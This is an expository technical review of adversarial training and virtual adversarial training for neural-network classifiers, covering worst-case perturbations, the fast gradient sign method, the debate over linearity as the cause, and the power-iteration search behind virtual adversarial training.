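# Training neural networks against worst-case input perturbations, for smoothness and for robustness

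## What it means for a classifier to be smooth near its data

Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training (VAT) train a neural network to keep its outputs stable when its inputs change slightly. Both methods search for the small change to each input that disturbs the network most, called the worst-case perturbation, and then adjust the network to reduce its effect. Adversarial training needs the correct label for each input, and its best-known use is protecting against people who tamper with inputs. VAT needs no labels, so it suits learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

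### Outputs, gradients and distances

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns a probability for each class. These probabilities form its output distribution, $p(y|x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable weights. Given a photograph of a cat, a network with two classes, cat and dog, might return (0.9, 0.1).

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to this gradient. Carrying backpropagation one stage further back, to the input, yields the gradient with respect to the input, which describes how much the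 loss would change if each pixel changed slightly with the weights fixed. The search for worst-case perturbations depends on this input gradient, which ordinary training does not use.

A perturbation $r$ is a list of numbers to add to the input, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. For a two-pixel input and $r = (0.3, -0.4)$, the L2 norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and the L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign, which is 0.4. The radius $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed, so a radius of 0.45 allows this perturbation under L-infinity but not under L2. The gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels, because an L-infinity limit lets all $d$ pixel values change by $\epsilon$ at once, which gives an L2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A claim of robustness therefore means little without both the norm and the radius.

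Changes in the output also need a measure, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If a perturbation moves the output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence with natural logarithms is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, about 0.23. The predicted class is still "cat", but the divergence reflects the drop in confidence. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.31. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) puts the output at the unperturbed input first.

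### The general objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set of allowed perturbations, for instance everything within radius $\epsilon$, and write the goal of training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+r, y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the data. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to bring that worst loss down. A single gradient step on the input gives a rough answer to the inner problem, and repeated steps give a better one.

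For unlabelled inputs there is no $y$ to put into the loss. Miyato and colleagues replace the inner quantity with the change in the network's own output, and minimise

$$\ell(\text{labelled data}) + \alpha \cdot \operatorname*{average}_{\text{all } x}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r)\big)\Big],$$

with $\ell$ the ordinary loss on the labels and $\alpha$ the weight of the smoothness penalty. The first term cannot be dropped. A network that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every input would be perfectly smooth, and useless. The penalty also ties the output at each point to itself, right or wrong, so it can make a mistake more stable as readily as a correct answer.

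If the worst-case loss is small, then by definition no perturbation in the allowed set can fool the network, and Mądry and colleagues present this as a guarantee. It covers only that set, not slightly larger perturbations or ones measured in another norm. It also depends on the search having found the true maximum. For a neural network, this maximization is non-concave, with many separate local peaks. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches ended at similar loss values, but they concede that isolated higher peaks may exist.

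### How labels spread to unlabelled points

Semi-supervised classification learns a classifier from some labelled examples and, usually, many more unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples show where inputs tend to lie. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), this helps only if the distribution of inputs carries information about their labels. Otherwise, unlabelled data do not improve accuracy and may lower it.

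The link usually comes from the cluster assumption, that points in the same dense region are likely to share a class. Equivalently, the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer flips, should run through regions with little data. The chapter's example is telling handwritten zeros from ones. A digit exactly on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, called the assumption the key to successful semi-supervised learning.

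Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, bounded the classification error in terms of the number of labels. The bound covers regions where the data density is at least a chosen threshold, and assumes that the more probable class is the same throughout each connected region. If the regions are known, a majority vote among the labelled points in each gives an error inside the regions that exceeds the best possible by at most $2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $\delta$ is a lower limit on how much data each relevant region holds and how lopsided its classes are. With $\delta = 0.3$, the bound is about 0.022 for 100 labels and 0.00025 for 200. Outside the dense regions, unlabelled data do not help, and the error falls at the much slower rates of ordinary supervised learning. The theorem concerns majority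 voting, not neural networks, and in practice one must estimate the regions from the unlabelled points, which adds error.

A smoothness penalty serves the same purpose without finding any clusters. If the decision boundary cuts through a dense region, many data points lie within $\epsilon$ of a place where the output flips, and each adds a large term to the penalty. Moving the boundary into an empty gap removes those terms because no data lie near it. The output is then consistent across the dense region, so a single labelled point there can determine the region's class. The label spreads between nearby points, even to inputs far from any labelled example.

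Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data in the plane, using 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. At first the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was highest along the boundary. After 10 updates the boundary still lay across the data, but with further training it moved away from them, and the network came to give points in the same cluster the same label. This is a favourable case because the clusters are two-dimensional and visible. With photographs, nobody can check by eye whether the classes lie in separate dense regions, or whether $\epsilon$ is large enough to link neighbouring points.

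### Adversarial, corrupted and new-source inputs

Robustness is a looser term than smoothness, because test inputs can differ from training inputs in several ways. In an adversarial shift, somebody chooses a perturbation to fit the particular network and input. Corruption is damage not aimed at the network, such as blur, fog or heavy compression. In a shift to a new source, the inputs are unaltered but come from another camera, another collection or another style of picture. Coping with such sources is called *domain generalisation*, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines as learning from a limited set of environments a predictor that works in all environments, including those absent from training.

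Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish worst-case accuracy over small, classifier-specific perturbations from average accuracy over corruptions that occur in the world. They estimated the average by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier with good average accuracy can still fail completely on a rare perturbation. A guarantee within a small radius around the training images does not cover thick fog, which can change pixels by much more than the radius allows, or a photograph from a new source, which is not close to any training image.

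Experiments support this reasoning, at least for the models of 2020. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often transferred little or not at all to unmodified images from new datasets. An exception was neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points above what their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. But adversarial training had also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images, and therefore the predicted scores. Compared with the same ResNet-50 architecture trained without it, the robust models were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the same frames.

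### Random noise, the older remedy

People made networks smoother by adding random noise to the training inputs long before anyone searched for worst-case perturbations. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes this as a common heuristic, with the drawback that training needs many more presentations of the data to average out the noise.

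Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed what the noise does. Let the network have outputs $y_k(x)$ and let training minimise the squared difference between outputs and targets. Add to each input a random vector with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in every coordinate, uncorrelated between coordinates. For small noise one can expand the network's output around the clean input. The terms linear in the noise average to zero. Two terms of order $\eta^2$ survive: one contains the squared first derivatives of the outputs, and the other multiplies the network's error by its second derivatives. At the minimum the network's output is, up to order $\eta^2$, the average target for each input, so the errors cancel and the term with second derivatives drops out. Training with noise is then equivalent to training on clean data with the added penalty

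$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\sum_{\text{inputs}}\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training inputs. This is a direct charge on sensitivity to the input, and the noise variance sets its price. Bishop derives a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss used in classification, with each squared derivative divided by $y_k(1-y_k)$, so that sensitivity costs more where the network is confident. The argument needs small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to get close to the average target.

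Random noise does make a classifier smoother, but it is spread over every direction of the input space, while a network may be dangerously sensitive in only one. Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance $\rho$, so that the shortest path to it runs along a single direction. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has, on average, a squared component of $1/d$ along that path, so a step of length $t$ typically moves only about $t/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary. Random noise must therefore be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation before it changes the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this scaling also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For the ImageNet photograph they use as an illustration, the factor is about 400, and the noise needed to fool the network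 is plainly visible, whereas the worst-case perturbation is not.

Their measurements support the geometry for a case between worst-case and random perturbations. They searched for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, where the predicted factor is $\sqrt{d/m}$, and averaged the results over 1,000 images for each of four networks. The results were within 10% of the prediction for subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. With a hundredth of the dimensions, a perturbation only ten times the minimum length is enough, so an attacker who controls a small, randomly chosen part of the space is still dangerous. Purely random noise is the case $m = 1$, where the theorem's curvature condition is strictest and its constants are loosest.

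The same dilution weakens noise as a training signal. For small perturbations, the KL divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, at a rate that depends on direction. Miyato and colleagues point out that random noise penalises the sum of these rates over a set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives), while the worst-case perturbation penalises only the largest. If one direction holds all the sensitivity, random noise of length $\epsilon$ produces on average only $1/d$ of the worst-case penalty. In theory, making the noise $\sqrt{d}$ times longer would make up the difference, but the small-noise approximation fails at that length, and the noise can obscure the image. Miyato and colleagues used random perturbation training as an experimental control. Their own method first finds the sensitive direction, then puts the whole length $\epsilon$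 into it.

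## The first worst-case perturbations, from the gradient of the loss, 2013 to 2015

Researchers first searched for worst-case perturbations to probe trained image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, looked almost the same to people as the originals.

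### A slow search

Take an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest $r$ for which the network labels $x+r$ as $l$. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

$$c\,\|r\| + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad\text{with every pixel of } x+r \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The loss is measured against the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the network towards that label, while the first term penalises longer perturbations. If $c$ is too large, the perturbation stays too short to change the label, and if $c$ is too small, it is longer than necessary, so they also searched over $c$. For each value, they ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps the pixels within their range. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients.

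The search succeeded on every image they tried. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square) over 64 images. They also used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, an average change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

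Perturbations made for one network also affected others, though much less at their original size. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits in half and trained a network on each half. The two networks were sensitive in similar directions, even though they shared no training images. Perturbations computed for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

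Szegedy and colleagues then tried training on such examples. They mixed a pool of them into the ordinary data and continually replaced part of the pool. The two-layer network's test error fell below 1.2%. Networks of that size reached about 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The results were preliminary, and test error improved only when the researchers also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

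The amount of computation required limited the method. Each perturbation needed its own optimisation, with many passes through the network for each value of $c$, and the stored examples became more out of date with every weight update. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called the procedure impractical for this reason and replaced the search with a formula.

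### One gradient step

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, now using the true label $y$. For a small perturbation,

$$L(\theta, x+r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g\cdot r.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $r$, so the inner maximisation reduces to making $g \cdot r$ as large as the radius allows.

Under an L2 limit, $g \cdot r$ equals $\|g\|_2\|r\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $r$ points along the gradient and has the full length $\epsilon$:

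$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{estimated rise in loss } \epsilon\|g\|_2.$$

Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel can move by up to $\epsilon$ whatever the others do. The best choice moves every pixel by the full amount, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$r = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{estimated rise in loss } \epsilon\|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring signs. Goodfellow and colleagues named this second step the fast gradient sign method. Either step takes one pass forward and one pass back through the network.

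A logistic model with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. It computes a score $z = w\cdot x + b$ and gives class 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the weights be $w = (3, 4)$, the score 1, the true class 1 and the perturbation radius 0.1. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient with respect to the input is about $(-0.81, -1.08)$, a negative multiple of the weights.

| Limit on the perturbation | Worst step | Score | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
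|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| L2, radius 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| L-infinity, radius 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 |

The linear estimate gives 0.448 and 0.502 for the two perturbed losses, both too low because the logistic loss curves upwards. The steps are still the exact worst cases within their limits, because the loss always rises as the score falls and the score is linear in the input. In a deep network, a step computed from the gradient is not guaranteed to be the worst case. The L-infinity step raises the loss more partly because its limit is looser, allowing an L2 length of 0.141.

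### Training on the step

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the clean and the perturbed loss,

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 L\big(\theta, x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), y\big),$$

and recomputed the perturbation with the current weights at every update. They used maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. With dropout, adversarial training lowered the MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. That was the best result yet reported for networks not told which pixels are neighbours, but statistically no different from the 0.79% of an earlier method.

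The effect on perturbed digits was much larger. At an L-infinity radius of 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under the gradient sign step from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, as expected from the geometry of random directions. The error rate was 86.2% when each pixel moved by exactly $\pm 0.25$ and 90.4% when the amount was uniformly random. The 17.9% is a weaker result than it looks, because the attack was the same single step used in training. The adversarially trained network also remained confident when it was wrong, with an average probability of 81.4% on its mistaken answers.

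It remained unsettled whether to perturb the input or the hidden layers. Perturbing the hidden layers had worked better in 2013, but Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing the input. They found that when hidden units were unbounded, training could make their outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

### Older penalties and robust optimisation

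If the linear estimate holds, the worst loss is roughly $L + \epsilon\|g\|$, in the appropriate norm, and training on the worst step is roughly the same as adding a penalty on the input gradient. Drucker and Le Cun had already trained networks with a similar penalty in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991). Their method, double backpropagation, added a term that depended on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and was meant to improve accuracy on new characters. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used a penalty on the squared norm of the loss gradient as a defence. The norm depends on the attack, as in the formulas above, so an L-infinity attack calls for the L1 norm.

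For some linear classifiers the correspondence is exact. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, $\max(1 - y(w\cdot x + b), 0)$ with $y = \pm1$, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty amounts to protection against a worst case. In its L2 form, their result is

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),\,0\big) = c\|w\|_2 + \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big),$$

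provided that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Some example then lies on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises in direct proportion to the perturbation's effect on the score. An adversary who spends the whole budget $c$ on that example raises the total loss by $c\|w\|_2$, and no division of the budget among several examples does better.

The budget in this theorem is shared by all the examples, whereas adversarial training gives each example its own radius. Xu and colleagues regarded separate limits as overly conservative, since with $m$ examples the disturbances could add up to $mc$. The distinction matters for the logistic model too. With a separate L-infinity radius for every example, and labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst-case loss is

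$$\ln\!\big(1 + \exp(-y(w\cdot x+b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big).$$

The penalty on the weights is inside the loss, so its effect, unlike that of ordinary L1 weight decay, shrinks for examples that the model classifies by a wide margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an L1 weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept their maxout network above 5% training error, while adversarial training at radius 0.25 worked well.

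In 2015 two papers formulated the training of deep networks as a worst-case problem. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) took its framework from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under any disturbance in a given set. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) described a contest between a learner and an adversary who may alter each training point. Both used the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues later used, which has no separate term for clean inputs. Both approximated the inner maximum with a single linearised step, which Shaham and colleagues expected to double the training time.

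Huang and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, the outer minimisation almost everywhere does not require differentiating through the search for the worst perturbation, even though that perturbation depends on the weights. One can find the maximiser, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient of the loss at the perturbed point. The result applies to the true maximiser, which a single step only approximates.

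Shaham and colleagues compared three norms. Under an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the changes, the linearised step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, and for some digits this was enough to change the label. They collected 1,203 adversarial digits that an ordinary network always misclassified, then tested networks trained with each kind of step. Accuracy on the collection was 80.0% after L-infinity training, 76.6% after L2 and 33.8% after L1. Accuracy on clean test digits rose slightly in every case, from 99.09% to as much as 99.33%. But the collection is an easier test than perturbations fitted to the network under attack, because it was computed against the ordinary network. They also fitted new perturbations to each network, but again used only the gradient sign step.

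Huang and colleagues attacked each network with steps computed from its own gradient. On MNIST, an L2 step of length 1.5 reduced the accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 51.9% with ordinary training, 90.7% with Goodfellow's method and 96.3% with their own. Their method also used L2 steps in training, the same kind as in the test.

The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an L2 radius of 0.5, Goodfellow's method kept 74.5% accuracy and the min-max version 76.0%. Ordinary training kept 42.0%, but adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable, raised this to 74.7% without training on adversarial examples. Either batch normalisation gave real protection or it made a single gradient step a poor attack, and a one-step test cannot show which. When both versions used batch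 normalisation, perturbing a hidden layer again did worse than perturbing the input, at 60.4% against 78.5%.

### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples occupy small pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, linearity. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the sign step changes the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $n = 784$ pixels, $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the score changes by 3.9, enough to lower a probability from 0.95 to about 0.27. They argued that common deep networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

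Several observations by Goodfellow and colleagues fit the linearity explanation. A logistic model that distinguished threes from sevens had 1.6% error, which rose to 99% after a sign step of radius 0.25. When they moved an image steadily along the sign direction, a maxout network's scores changed in nearly straight lines. The wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step lengths, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain some of the shared mistakes.

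The argument from dimension is incomplete because the score of a typical image can also grow with the number of pixels. Suppose that typical images of two classes have the values $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ in every pixel and that all the weights equal $m$. The score of a typical image then has magnitude $\mu m n$, and the attack changes it by $\epsilon m n$. Both grow in proportion to $n$, so the attack succeeds only if $\epsilon$ exceeds $\mu$, however many pixels there are. High dimension makes the model vulnerable when it puts weight on directions in which the classes hardly differ.

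Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument for the linear explanation of adversarial examples unconvincing, and described classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. They also pointed out that the perturbations that fool a logistic model on images of the digits 3 and 7 look very different from those that fool a deep network on ImageNet. They proposed instead that the data lie on a thin sheet within the input space, and that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary is tilted so that it runs close to the sheet.

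In a simple example, all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with one class at $-1$ and the other at $+1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$ classify every data point identically, but the boundary is at distance 1 from each class with the first and only $1/\sqrt{101}$, about 0.1, with the second. The shortest path to the second boundary is almost perpendicular to the axis. Training on this data alone would leave the useless weight of 10 unchanged, but weight decay would shrink it. Consistent with this, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that strengthening the weight decay on a linear digit classifier raised the average change needed to cause a misclassification from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14 per pixel. Test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

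Both classifiers in the small case are linear, so tilting corrects the linear explanation without overturning it. Linearity explains why a single gradient step is an effective attack on ordinary networks, but it does not by itself make a model fragile. It also does not fully explain the behavior of networks trained against that step. If the loss were linear throughout the allowed set, one step would find the maximum and more steps would not help, but multi-step searches later succeeded against networks that had withstood a single step.

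### The need for a label

All these methods assume that the label $y$ remains correct throughout the allowed set. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to asking for labels at new points and having a crude labeller copy them from the nearest known example. The methods also need the label to compute their gradient, so with 100 labelled digits and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, adversarial training can smooth the network only around the 100 labelled ones. Miyato and colleagues removed this restriction in 2015 with a penalty that needs no labels.

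## A worst case without labels, found by power iteration, 2015 to 2017

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation is the one that moves the network's output furthest from the true label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) instead uses the perturbation that moves the output furthest from its value at the unperturbed input $x$. The KL divergence $D(r) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q(r))$ measures this change, where $p$ is the output distribution at $x$ and $q(r)$ is the output distribution at $x+r$. The maximum of $D(r)$ over all $r$ with $\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon$ is the virtual adversarial loss at $x$.

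The word "virtual" refers to the network's own prediction, which replaces the missing label. In 2017 Miyato and colleagues justified this by arguing that the prediction should be close to the true distribution of labels when there are many labelled examples. That argument is weak for semi-supervised learning, where labels are few, so the case for the penalty there depends on the cluster assumption instead.

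The two papers define "local distributional smoothness" (LDS) with opposite signs. In the 2015 paper, LDS is minus the divergence, so a larger value means a smoother network, and training maximises it together with the log-likelihood of the labels. In the 2017 paper, LDS is the divergence itself, and training minimises it. One passage of the 2017 paper still uses the 2015 convention. It treats the larger regularisation term of a network trained with VAT as a sign that the network is smoother than the baseline, although under the 2017 definition the smoother network has the smaller value.

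### A gradient of zero

The fast methods of 2014 follow the gradient of the loss at the unperturbed input. For the virtual adversarial loss, that gradient is zero because the divergence is smooth, never negative, and equal to zero at $r = 0$, so it has a minimum there. The formula $\epsilon g/\|g\|_2$ then becomes zero divided by zero.

Writing the gradient out makes the difference from adversarial training clear. Most classifiers compute a score $f_k$ for each of $C$ classes and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the scores, a matrix whose $k$-th row is the gradient of $f_k$ with respect to the input. Then

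$$\nabla D(r) = J(x+r)^\top\big(q(r) - p\big).$$

Each class's score gradient is weighted by the change in that class's probability. The gradient used in adversarial training is the same expression with $p$ replaced by the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Unless the network is already certain of the right answer, the bracket is nonzero at $r = 0$, so a single step has a direction to follow. In VAT, the bracket is zero at $r = 0$ because $q(0) = p$.

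### From curvature to an eigenvector

With no slope to follow, the search has to use curvature. Near $r = 0$, the second-order expansion is

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Because $H$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ can be chosen perpendicular to one another, and because $D$ has a minimum at zero, no eigenvalue is negative.

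Any perturbation is a sum of components $c_i$ along these eigenvectors, and $r^\top H r = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. The radius limits $\sum_i c_i^2$ to $\epsilon^2$. The best use of that budget is to spend all of it on the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$:

$$r \approx \epsilon\, u_1, \qquad D(r) \approx \tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_1.$$

Finding $u_1$ directly is impractical for images. An ImageNet classifier that takes 150,528 numbers as input has a Hessian with about 22.7 billion entries for every image, and the running time of standard eigenvector routines grows with the cube of the input size.

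Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector using only matrix-vector products. It starts from a random unit vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces $v$ with $Hv/\|Hv\|_2$. Each multiplication by $H$ scales the component along $u_i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the ratio of the component along $u_1$ to the component along $u_2$ grows by a factor of $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$. The method fails only if the starting vector is perpendicular to $u_1$, which has probability zero for a random start.

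For example, power iteration might start from $(0.6, 0.8)$ on a Hessian with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The dominant eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, and the largest value of $v^\top Hv$ over unit vectors is 4.

| Iterations | Direction $v$ | $v^\top H v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | 2.08 |
| 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 3.70 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.083) | 3.98 |

The ratio of the two components goes from 3:4 to 3:1 to 12:1, growing fourfold each time.

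It remains to multiply by $H$ without computing it. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient of $D$ changes as $r$ moves along $v$. For a tiny step $\xi$,

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi v) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi v)}{\xi},$$

because the gradient at zero vanishes. The same fact that defeated the single gradient step now saves half the work. Rescaling $v$ to length 1 also cancels the division by $\xi$, so one iteration amounts to moving the input by $\xi v$, computing the gradient of the divergence there and normalising it. A multiplication by a matrix with billions of entries becomes one backpropagation.

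Miyato and colleagues set the step size $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in all their 2017 experiments. They had noted in 2015 that the exact product can also be computed for neural networks, but was awkward to program in some of the software of the time. The step size may not matter much. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) adapted the search to a related penalty, used a step of 10 and saw no significant effect from changing it in any of his tasks. One possible reason is that, by the gradient formula, the result is a combination of the class-score gradients at the shifted point for any step size.

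### The algorithm and its cost

For each input in a batch, the computation runs as follows:

1. Compute the output $p$ at $x$ with the current weights, and store it as a constant.
2. Draw a random direction $v$ from a Gaussian distribution and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute the output at $x + \xi v$, backpropagate the divergence from $p$ to the perturbation, and scale the resulting gradient to length 1. This is the new $v$. Repeat the step $K$ times.
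4. Set $r = \epsilon v$.
5. Compute the divergence between $p$ and the output at $x + r$, and backpropagate it to the weights, treating $p$ and $r$ as constants.

The optimiser then adds $\alpha$ times the average of these weight gradients to the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled examples. The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor $\epsilon$ in the fourth step, although the formula in the text includes it. CleverHans, a software library of attacks on neural networks, implements the search in about a dozen lines, using one iteration, $\xi = 10^{-6}$ and a radius of 2 by default.

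The fifth step holds fixed two quantities that depend on the weights. One is the perturbation. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried differentiating through the search, but found that the derivative of $r$ changed erratically with the weights and gave no effective regularisation. Ignoring it improved both the network's smoothness and its accuracy on new data. The result of Huang and colleagues gives some theoretical support for ignoring the derivative, since with the true maximiser it would contribute nothing almost everywhere.

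The other fixed quantity is $p$, the output at the clean input, and no such theorem covers it. If neither output were fixed, training could reduce the divergence by changing either one. Holding $p$ fixed makes it a target, and training pulls the output at the perturbed point towards it. Miyato and colleagues adopted this version because it gave even better results on new data. Terjék also found this choice important when he used his penalty for semi-supervised classification of CIFAR-10, but letting both outputs change worked better when he applied the penalty to the critic of a generative network, which scores real and generated images. The choice seems to suit classification, and does not follow from the definition of smoothness.

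With $K$ power iterations, each update takes $K + 2$ backpropagations: $K$ for the search, one for the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights, and one for the labelled loss. Miyato and colleagues used $K = 1$ in nearly all their experiments because more iterations did not notably improve the results, and they put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

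### The Fisher-information form

Differentiating the gradient formula once more reveals what $H$ contains. The derivative has two parts. One involves the change in $J$, multiplied by $q(r) - p$, and disappears at $r = 0$. The other involves the change in the probabilities, which for the softmax function is $(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

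$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

The outer factors describe how the pixels affect the scores, and the middle one how the scores affect the probabilities.

This matrix is a form of Fisher information, which statisticians use to measure how sharply a probability distribution depends on a parameter. Here the input is the parameter. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016), in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, pointed out the connection between VAT and Fisher information. The explicit factorisation appears in a derivation by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. They start from the usual definition,

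$$\sum_k p_k \,\big(\nabla_x \log p_k\big)\big(\nabla_x \log p_k\big)^\top,$$

and arrive at the same product.

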